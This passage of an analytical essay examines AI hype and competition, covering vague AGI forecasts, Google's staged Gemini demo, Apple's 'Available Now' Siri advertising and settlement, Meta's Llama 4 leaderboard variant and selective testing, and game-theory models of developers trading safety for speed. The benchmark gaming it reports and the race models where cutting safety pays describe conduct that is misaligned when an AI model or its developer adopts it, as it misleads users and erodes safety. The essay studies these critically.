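Anyone could have tested the 100-day claim with simple arithmetic, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines promises that are much harder to check. It describes "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilization, which is nearly impossible to verify now because so much is uncertain and the date is so far off. Deep hype can therefore attract money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which has to produce results fairly soon.

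Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is resilient because it is vague. Researchers disagree about what "general" means, and promoters leave open what AGI will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Promoters of a general technology can move on to another use if one fails, whereas a drug's makers have little else to offer if it fails to treat the disease it was meant for.

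The forecasts are vague, but some less so than others. Belsunces Gonçalves collects several from the heads and founders of AI companies.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would prove it wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind, 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | No single outcome, but people can score it alongside his other forecasts |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Nothing before about 2030, and "a few" could stretch well into the 2030s |
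| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024 | AGI as early as 2026, or much later | Almost nothing |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | No sign of AGI by the end of 2030, if people can agree on what counts |

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, promoters present AGI as both imminent and distant, which justifies urgent investment while sparing them from delivering soon. The forecasts do conflict, but they come from different people, who may disagree. Altman's contradictions are better evidence. He has said both that the world would mostly go on in the same way after AGI and that the price of many goods would eventually "fall dramatically". Belsunces Gonçalves also says that timelines often shift with funding and competition. Testing that would require comparing the dates of many forecasts with those of funding rounds. Legg, at least, made his forecast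 long before the present contest between AI companies.

People can now test at least one part of these promises, and it is coming true. In 2023 OpenAI promised that AGI could help people discover new scientific knowledge, and in May 2026 it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a result that outside mathematicians checked. But a proof in geometry is very weak evidence that goods will become cheap, and Altman gave no deadline for his forecast about prices beyond the word "eventually".

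Intermediate results can also mislead people who stop measuring. The growth of internet traffic in 1995 and 1996 was real, but people kept quoting it for years after the growth had slowed. A distant promise therefore needs new measurements as well as impressive old ones.

### Is the problem that hype is false?

If hype does harm because it is inaccurate, helping people understand the technology is the obvious remedy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) recommends better technical literacy, along with regulation and more democratic input, even though it argues that AI companies benefit from public confusion and fear.

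Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) reject this diagnosis in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, arguing that hype is a problem because it entrenches the AI industry, whether or not it describes AI correctly. By entrenchment they mean that power and resources become concentrated in the industry, AI spreads rapidly through other sectors, and the public loses control over the technology's direction. Instead of literacy, they recommend "contestation", in which people undermine the legitimacy of those who promote AI and organize to pursue alternatives. LaCroix and colleagues also deny that hype merely distorts an otherwise neutral description. They argue that announcements and excited news stories both create and reflect the sense of urgency.

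The history of the 100-day claim partly supports both sides. Coffman and Odlyzko first published their more accurate estimate in 1998, but the claim survived for at least two more years because people who knew better had reasons not to correct it. Accurate information did work at WorldNet, where customers noticed the lower figure and asked about it. The claim also drew in competitors rather than entrenching the industry that repeated it, and by 2002 most of the long-distance data companies had filed for bankruptcy.

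Chowdhary and colleagues can explain why someone might worry about a true claim. OpenAI's disproof was accurate, but it may still have helped the company attract money and influence, which a critic who objects only to falsehoods would have no reason to criticize. Yet their argument still depends partly on whether claims are accurate. An urgent claim that AI is about to transform most jobs is a useful public warning if it is true and creates pressure to buy if it is false, so we have to examine the claim to know which it is. Showing that stories about AI concentrate the industry would also take separate evidence, since the cost of chips and the usefulness of the products could do so too.

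### The case for shared expectations

People who fund an uncertain technology have to commit money before they know whether it will work. Van Lente has argued that expectations help them do this by giving a new field some protection from early criticism, suggesting which direction to take, and allowing people who depend on one another to coordinate. Network builders and equipment makers, for example, will each hold back if they doubt that the other will invest. According to Odlyzko's summary, the 100-day figure spurred equipment makers and local telephone companies to work harder in the mid-1990s, when it was roughly true.

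Mistaken expectations can still lead people to fund something valuable. The people who built the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, expected it to be more resilient than the telephone network and to use its lines more efficiently. Odlyzko wrote around the end of 2000 that neither had happened yet. Email, which the planners had not required, was the main reason people used the network in its first two decades.

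This is a good defence of shared expectations, but a weaker one of exaggeration. Telephone networks were growing by about 10% a year, so a network that doubled every year was already extraordinary. Odlyzko points out that annual doubling, like the myth of faster growth, meant companies needed new ways of planning, although it sounded less dramatic. It might also have raised less money, though we can't know how much less. Global Crossing, which laid a cable across the Atlantic, attracted investors with a plan that assumed demand would roughly double each year, though some of them may have had the faster figure in mind. The plan's forecast was about right, but the company failed, partly because competitors who believed the myth laid their own cables.

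## What AI companies have claimed since 2023 and what was delivered

In December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google published a video in which its new Gemini model appeared to chat with someone about what they were doing. The person holds out a fist, an open hand and two fingers, and Gemini immediately recognises rock, paper, scissors. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and typed questions instead of video and speech, and one question hinted that this was a game. Google published the real prompts for developers and admitted in a note under the video that it had cut delays and shortened answers. It did not say in the note that the spoken conversation was staged, and confirmed this only after Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked. People could talk to Gemini about live video by 2025, more than a year after Google had presented this as something the model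 could already do.

### Apple's new Siri

In June 2024 Apple was also behind its competitors in AI. Siri, the voice assistant on its phones, could not hold the kind of conversation that had made ChatGPT famous. Two days before Apple's annual developer conference, Fortune (2024) reported that the company's best language model wasn't ready and quoted the analyst Andrew Cornwall as saying that Apple was "playing catch-up". According to Tom's Guide's *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, before ChatGPT appeared Apple had not considered a set of AI features like the one it was about to announce.

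At the conference, Apple showed a video in which Siri found a flight in the user's emails and checked its status, found lunch plans in the user's messages, and plotted a route on a map. Apple said Siri would be able to use personal information, understand what was on screen and act across apps. Apple began advertising these abilities in September along with the iPhone 16, and its website described them under the heading "Available Now", although they were not yet available. In March 2025, Apple announced that they would be late.

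Apple's executives and some of its staff disagree about how much of the new Siri existed in June 2024. MacRumors' *Report Reveals Internal Chaos Behind Apple's Siri Failure* (2025) summarises an article in The Information about the Siri team. According to that article, the video surprised some team members because they had never seen working versions of the features, and only a coloured ribbon around the edge of the screen ran on test devices. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in Ulanoff's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025) that a first version was working before the conference, and that Apple had "high confidence" it could deliver the features by December, or by spring at the latest. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, said that the features worked as shown but made too many errors. 9to5Mac asked how many attempts it took to film a successful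 demonstration.

Both accounts could be true if a small group had a prototype that most of the Siri team never saw. Bloomberg's sources also said that Apple had attached the new system to the old Siri. Individual features looked good, so a demonstration could succeed, but they broke down when engineers combined them for the product, and fixing one bug produced three more. This fits Federighi's explanation that Apple spent months improving the first version before deciding that it needed a more unified design.

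In June Apple was describing features still to come. If Federighi is right about the prototype and the expected date, the announcement was sincere optimism, or perhaps an honest forecast that failed. Apple's September advertising used the words "Available Now", when the company could tell without a forecast that people who bought an iPhone 16 that month could not use the new Siri. The advertising was therefore an overpromise, whatever the engineers expected to finish by December.

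When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern asked Federighi whether the demonstration had been vaporware, he replied that Apple had filmed "real working software", according to Cult of Mac. His reply answers the accusation that Apple invented the whole thing, but vaporware also includes products that arrive much later than promised, even if a working prototype existed.

### The watchdog and the settlement

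In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, objected to Apple's "Available Now" claim because Apple had released some of the features after the phone went on sale (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). These features, which included custom emoji and a tool that picks out important notifications, came out between October 2024 and March 2025. Apple had explained the delay only in footnotes and small print. The watchdog did not review the Siri claims, because Apple had already withdrawn them. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since come out but promised to follow the recommendations.

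Lawyers for customers suing Apple for exaggeration also overstated their evidence. Their filing, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, King, Cotchett and colleagues, 2026), repeated an allegation that the watchdog had found that "available now" misled people about Siri. The watchdog's own summary contains no such finding.

Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a class action over its marketing. The settlement was filed for approval in a federal court in California on 5 May 2026. Apple had argued that its marketing was not misleading because it had said from the start that the features would arrive over time and had already delivered nearly two dozen of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, makes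 no finding about whether Apple did anything wrong. The court has not yet given final approval. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports that the court has moved the final hearing from September 2027 to 24 February 2027.

The settlement covers about 37 million phones. The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it can rise as high as $95 or fall below $25, depending on how many people claim. If the lawyers receive the maximum fee of $70 million and the other costs are as estimated, about $174 million will remain. That would pay for about 7 million phones at $25 or 1.8 million at $95.

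*What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' experts estimated that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone. For 37 million phones, that is about $2.3 billion, or nine times what Apple agreed to pay. The estimate comes from experts hired by one side, and the buyers might have won nothing at trial. But even if the estimate is several times too high, Apple would pay less in this settlement than it gained from the advertising. Customers will also receive nothing until more than two and a half years after the announcement.

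Apple (2026) announced the features again on 8 June 2026 under the name Siri AI. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) reported that users could get them in beta on 14 September. That was 21 months later than Federighi had first hoped. Apple trained the new system using a competitor's models, Google's Gemini, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called the result "practical but plain".

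The phones covered by the settlement can run Siri AI, so many American buyers eventually got what they had seen advertised. At launch, Siri AI was not available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that outperformed them, and The Information reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Meta released Llama 4 in April.

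Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. This put it second, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people could not download the model that earned the score. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* explains that Meta had entered a different version, optimised for conversation. When the Arena's operators tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd.

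Meta had labelled the version on the Arena "experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But it had not made clear that the score did not apply to the model it was releasing. The Arena's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred, and they changed their rules.

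Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". In the interview, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different tests to get better scores. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was furious and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but his account of the testing agrees with what the operators had found.

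His admission does not support a more serious accusation made at the time, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the generative AI group, denied the accusation. Using a different model for each test is misleading because no customer can download a model that has all the advertised scores.

### The best of 27

A company can also mislead people with genuine scores through selective disclosure, which means publishing the favourable results of many tests and withholding the rest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena without publishing the disappointing scores. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

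To see why the number matters, suppose that a company enters 27 equally good models. Each model's score is its true level plus a random error, since a limited number of people vote and their tastes differ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one model has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is much larger:

1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46.

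On average, the best of the 27 scores is almost exactly two standard deviations above the true level, so the company can publish a score that is too high without changing any votes.

On the Arena's scale, a model that wins a share p of its votes against another leads by 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. If each model receives 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, the standard deviation of its share of wins is about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the scale. The best of 27 versions would then gain about 13 points by luck. That could lift a model past several rivals with similar scores, but it is far too little to explain the fall from second place to 32nd. Most of Meta's advantage must have come from adapting a version to what voters like.

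The calculation assumes that the models are equally good, but companies test different versions because some may really be better. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation τ, and the random error has standard deviation σ, then luck accounts on average for a share

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the winner's lead over the average version. When σ and τ are equal, half the lead is luck and half is real.

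The Arena's operators made a similar point in their reply to the paper. They argued that nobody thinks it unfair that the best shooter in basketball has the highest shooting percentage. They said that private testing helps companies discover what people prefer, that any developer can submit models, and that the leaderboard shows only the released version's score. They also argued that votes cast after release soon correct a lucky score.

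These answers are reasonable for the leaderboard, although Llama 4 had shown that the rule about released versions was not working. They are less reassuring about announcements, because a company advertises its score on launch day, before many new votes have come in, and few people check a month later whether it has fallen. Readers could allow for luck if they knew how many versions the company had tried, but companies that disclose results selectively don't reveal that number.

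### Are warnings of danger also marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Critics have suspected AI companies of doing this on purpose since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions.

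Anthropic faced the same suspicion in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones, and it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Hacking involves at least two skills: finding a flaw in a program that might let an attacker in, and exploiting it by writing an attack that works. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much Mythos had improved the ability to find flaws in practice.

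Anthropic therefore had good reason to warn about exploitation, and people who dismissed the warning as just marketing were wrong. Claims that Mythos had transformed the search for flaws went beyond the evidence.

The review can't establish Anthropic's motives, because a true warning may still attract customers. Anthropic gave up sales by holding Mythos back, whereas if it had wanted only publicity, it could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. But the lost sales were limited, because on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricting a product to a few organisations may also make it seem more desirable. The two months of restricted access are therefore consistent with real worry, and also with an awareness that the worry would improve the company's image.

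### Bold claims that came true

AI companies have also made ambitious claims that they fulfilled, at least in part.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February 2025 | GPT-4.5 within weeks and GPT-5 within months | OpenAI released them on 27 February and 7 August 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Not true of programming in general by September, but Amodei said in October that it was true at Anthropic |
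| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out new insights | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 |
| Apple, June 2026 | Siri AI would be available as a beta later in the year | Apple released it in English on 14 September 2026 and added languages in October |

In the first case, Altman met his dates but didn't deliver everything he had promised. He had promised free ChatGPT users unlimited access to GPT-5 at its standard setting, but OpenAI limited how many messages they could send. Someone who checks only the release date would count this as a success, but a user who reached the limit after ten messages might not.

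Altman's forecast about new insights was bolder, and several months later Kevin Weil, his vice-president for science, was still more cautious than Altman. The forecast turned out to be right, but a chief executive who makes many optimistic forecasts will sometimes be right when a careful colleague is wrong.

Apple's second announcement was more cautious than its first, perhaps because Apple had broken the promise it made in the first. Federighi had told Ulanoff in 2025 that Apple would not give a date until the new design worked well enough internally. When Apple announced Siri AI, developers could test most versions of it the same day.

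### Was competition the cause?

Apple, Meta and Google all made inflated claims while people saw them as behind in AI. We would expect this if pressure to catch up leads companies to exaggerate. But they might have made the same claims without that pressure, by mistake or because companies generally describe their products as favourably as they can.

The best evidence that competition inflated a claim would be a document showing that someone changed the claim because of a rival, such as an email asking marketing to bring an announcement forward. A change in the company's habits once the pressure began would also help. If the cause was ordinary salesmanship, the company should also exaggerate about products that no rival threatened, and companies that are ahead should exaggerate as much as those that are behind. If it was an honest mistake, the people who made the claim should have believed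 it and corrected it soon after learning the truth.

Apple comes closest to showing that competition inflated a claim. It was publicly under competitive pressure before it announced the new Siri, and the announcement broke with its usual practice. According to MacRumors, Apple had previously shown only features that already worked on test devices. Federighi said that Apple showed the new Siri early because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its plans for AI. He didn't mention competitors, but their releases were largely the reason for that demand.

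There is also evidence against this explanation. Apple announced a wireless charger called AirPower in 2017 and never released it, according to Tom's Guide, although it was not trying to catch up with anyone in chargers. Former employees told The Information that Apple's AI leaders had shown little urgency after ChatGPT appeared. John Giannandrea, who ran the AI group, did not see chatbot makers as serious threats and reportedly blamed the marketing teams for promoting unfinished features. Perhaps the people who felt the pressure did not know how well the software worked. The plaintiffs' lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of pages of Apple's documents, which might show who decided what, but they will not present them at trial because of the settlement.

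Error may explain the June video, but it can't explain why "Available Now" stayed above a description of features that no customer had. The reason could be pressure to catch up with competitors, or carelessness that nobody hurried to correct because the phones were selling.

Meta was also under pressure, and error is an unlikely explanation because someone had to choose which version to enter. But LeCun said only that the team wanted better results, which is true of every team. Meta privately tested 27 versions, which suggests unusual effort, though a company with many engineers might test many versions regardless of its competitive position.

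OpenAI did something similar while it was ahead. In December 2024 it announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. The version it released the following April solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had probably used much more computing power in its own test, and it had said that the result came from an intensive setting. But as with Meta's score, customers could not buy the system that had earned the headline result.

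The evidence that competition shaped Google's video is mostly circumstantial. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, so Google was under pressure. But companies staged product videos long before anyone worried about chatbots, and no public document shows that a rival's product affected this video. Anthropic's warning about Mythos doesn't fit the theory that pressure from rivals inflates claims, because Anthropic was ahead in the ability it was describing.

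### Why scandals cannot give a rate

These are memorable cases, so they can't show how often AI companies overpromise. Even with a complete list of claims, the rate would depend on what counts as delivering on a claim.

The share of features Apple announced in 2024 but failed to deliver on time depends on how failures are counted. Apple said that it had delivered nearly two dozen features and that the lawsuit concerned two more. Counting only those two as failures gives a rate of about one in twelve. Including the five other features that the watchdog found Apple had advertised too early raises it to more than a quarter. Both calculations give an upgraded Siri the same weight as a custom emoji, although a Morgan Stanley survey cited by Clarkson and colleagues found that prospective iPhone buyers wanted the new Siri more than any other feature.

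## What racing does to safety and to promises about safety

A developer that skimps on safety can finish sooner, but something is more likely to go wrong. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked out when a developer gains by taking that risk. Their models can't predict what real companies will do, but they show which facts matter.

### When carelessness pays

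Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or careless. If both make the same choice, they are equally fast and equally likely to win. A careless developer is faster than a careful one but has a 30% chance of a setback, such as an accident that forces it to withdraw its product. A developer that has a setback loses to a rival that hasn't had one. If both have a setback, nobody wins.

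Two careful developers expect 50 each. If only one is careless, it expects 70 and its careful rival expects 30. If both are careless, each wins when only the rival has a setback, and half the time when neither does:

100 × (0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7²) = 45.5.

| Setback risk | Both careful | Careless against careful | Careful against careless | Both careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50 | 70 | 30 | 45.5 |
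| 45% | 50 | 55 | 45 | 39.9 |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 60 | 32 |

If carelessness carries a 30% chance of a setback, each developer gains by being careless whatever the other does (70 instead of 50 if the other is careful, 45.5 instead of 30 if the other is careless). Both therefore choose carelessness and end up worse off than if both had been careful, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The chance that at least one of them has a setback is then 51%.

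At 60%, a developer does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. Between about 41% and 50%, each developer does best by choosing the opposite of its rival.

So a race does not always destroy safety, and developers will choose to be careful if carelessness would hurt them enough. But the model includes only setbacks that lose a developer the prize, not accidents that mainly hurt other people. A high risk also won't make developers careful if they underestimate it. A developer that believes its own reassuring publicity and mistakes a 60% risk for a 30% one will be careless and worse off as a result.

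### Does it help to know who is ahead?

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which developers start with different capabilities and choose how much safety to give up. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out how it works. Each developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that costs everyone everything. "Enmity" measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, where 1 means as bad as the disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety is

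lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The reason is clearest when enmity is 1. The trailing developer gets nothing from a rival's victory, so it gives up all its safety to catch up, and the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with a lead of 0.5 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

This suggests that exaggerating progress could make a disaster more likely. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5, but its rival convinces it that the gap is only 0.1. The leader cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.1 and still wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90% although nobody's technology has changed. This example puts a false belief into the formula from Armstrong and his co-authors, who did not model false claims. A leader may also discount the boast if it knows its rival has reason to exaggerate.

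Accurate information can also do harm. Suppose two developers have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third and the average risk rises to 67%. With five developers whose capabilities are all public, the average risk is 83%.

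In that model the highest score always wins, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, consider this unrealistic because research involves luck. In their version, a state whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives 98%. They expect m to be high when a new technology is a refinement of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works.

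When states' capabilities become public, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky overall than leaving each state to know only its own capability, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead gives a large advantage. Anyone who wants AI companies to reveal their progress for safety's sake therefore needs to judge how much a small lead matters.

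These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, there are two states, their capabilities are fixed in advance, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, a disaster hurts both states equally, and all the information is true. Because capability is fixed, a claim can't attract the money and staff that would make it come true, which is much of what AI companies hope their claims will do.

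### When a warning spurs a rival

A claimed lead discourages a rival mainly when the rival thinks it can no longer catch up, since more investment would then be wasted. A company that bluffs to keep others out of a market hopes for this reaction. But a rival that thinks it can still catch up has a reason to hurry. Hostility also affects the response. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the competitors are only moderately hostile or the country behind is not very capable.

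Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own model. If the laboratory publishes the evidence, others can protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so the warning is also a sign of progress, and a rival may respond by making its next big investment sooner.

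A confirmed danger makes it riskier for the rival to rush, while the laboratory's progress makes it more urgent to catch up. The rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least

(c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is the value of speeding up if the laboratory is advanced, v_L is its value otherwise, c is the cost of speeding up, and h is the extra risk from the confirmed danger. With invented values of 50, 10, 20 and 10, the threshold is 50%.

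Suppose that 70% of dangerous findings occur at advanced laboratories. If laboratories published every finding, the rival would speed up every time. But an advanced laboratory loses more when the rival speeds up, because it has a larger lead to lose, so it keeps quiet more often. Say an advanced laboratory loses 20 units when the rival speeds up and any other laboratory loses 10, either gains 11 from publishing a warning, and the burden of preparing one varies evenly between 0 and 50 units. Advanced laboratories then publish 6% of their findings and the others 14%, so a warning is equally likely to come from either kind. This puts the rival exactly at its threshold for speeding up, and it does so after 40% of warnings.

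Suppose that a government rewards warnings, so that each is worth 16.5. Laboratories publish 50% more warnings, and the rival speeds up after 60% of them instead of 40%, so warnings that set off an acceleration become 2.25 times as common. Yet every warning is still true, and the same mix of laboratories publishes them, so an official who reviewed only the warnings would notice nothing wrong.

Ding proves that warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident if lowering that risk is the laboratory's only reward for publishing them. If they didn't, the laboratory would not accept the cost of publishing and the rival speeding up in response. If the laboratory also gets an outside reward, warnings may not lower the risk. Sharing some warnings confidentially can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public one.

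The model has one laboratory, one rival and one decision. It assumes that nobody can fake a warning and that a warning contains no direct information about how good the AI system is. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did contain such information, because the company published test results with its warning. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives selected users access for cybersecurity work, but Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

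There is better evidence that rumours can prompt a competitor to act. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI did not wait for confirmation, although this was a contest over mathematics and nobody had to compromise safety to enter it.

### When countries would rather pause

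Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically useful work) usually say that no country would stick to it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which carries no risk, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The model also allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. Earlier models ruled this out by treating a catastrophe only as the loss of the prize for winning.

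Depending on the numbers, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. In a fourth case, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why uncertainty helps. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely. A state that races against a paused rival wins 90% of the time, so it expects

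0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C),

which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2. Now suppose the technology is so uncertain that racing wins only 70% of the time. Racing then pays only if C is below about 0.9, so a state will keep to the pause even if it fears a catastrophe much less.

The model's uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues treat the question of who is ahead separately, as a gap in capability, and find that pausing is hardest when the two states are equally capable.

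If the model is right, confident forecasts of superintelligence make a pause less likely, and warnings of catastrophe make it more likely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made such forecasts, but they also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The model doesn't show whether the forecasts or the warnings have influenced governments more. It also leaves out how each state would check that the other had paused, and it assumes that states either stop completely or race, with no option in between.

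### People and language models in a race game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models from seven sources played a race game with how people had played it in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. In each round, two players secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, but may lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps its small earnings from each round but doesn't get the prize, even if the winner has a setback.

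Under these rules, a player can gain by choosing Unsafe once, even when choosing it every round would leave them worse off. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe every time, that player would expect only about 49. If that player chose Unsafe just once, they would win the race with a 7% chance of a setback, and expect about 103.

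Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicted that the most common strategy would become more cautious as the risk rose. At 60% risk, it would be to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy. But people's choices did not clearly differ between these two conditions. In an analysis not planned in advance, a player's later Unsafe choices were related to the opponent's last move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move.

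The language models had no common strategy, but they tended towards extremes and varied less than people did. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often but react differently to risk or to falling behind. Some could recite the rules and still lose track of the score. Changing the labels for the two choices, without changing the game, could also change what a model did later. The game is therefore a poor guide to what AI agents would do in a real race. The human results are more informative, but the players risked only their winnings and didn't have to explain to a board or investors why they were behind.

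### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In the opening example, both developers would gain from an agreement to be careful, but each would gain even more by breaking it. A promise of care therefore helps only if others can check it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made such promises to the White House, which no law required them to keep. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, to publish what their models could and could not do, and to guard the models' "weights", the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

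*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

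These figures measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some companies in the sample mostly don't develop models, so they had fewer weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promise changed anything the companies did.

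The six highest scores belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were among the companies competing hardest. If racing simply made companies neglect their promises, we would expect these six to score low. But they are also large companies with more staff to write reports, most of them signed early, and they attract more scrutiny, so the scores can't isolate the effect of competition. Nobody set up a system to monitor the promises, which matters again now that companies have signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord of September 2026.

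### Safety frameworks with a clause about rivals

Companies have since made more detailed promises in "frontier safety frameworks", which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

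Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some promises. In February 2025 xAI had committed to let outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which is much harder to test. It also added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

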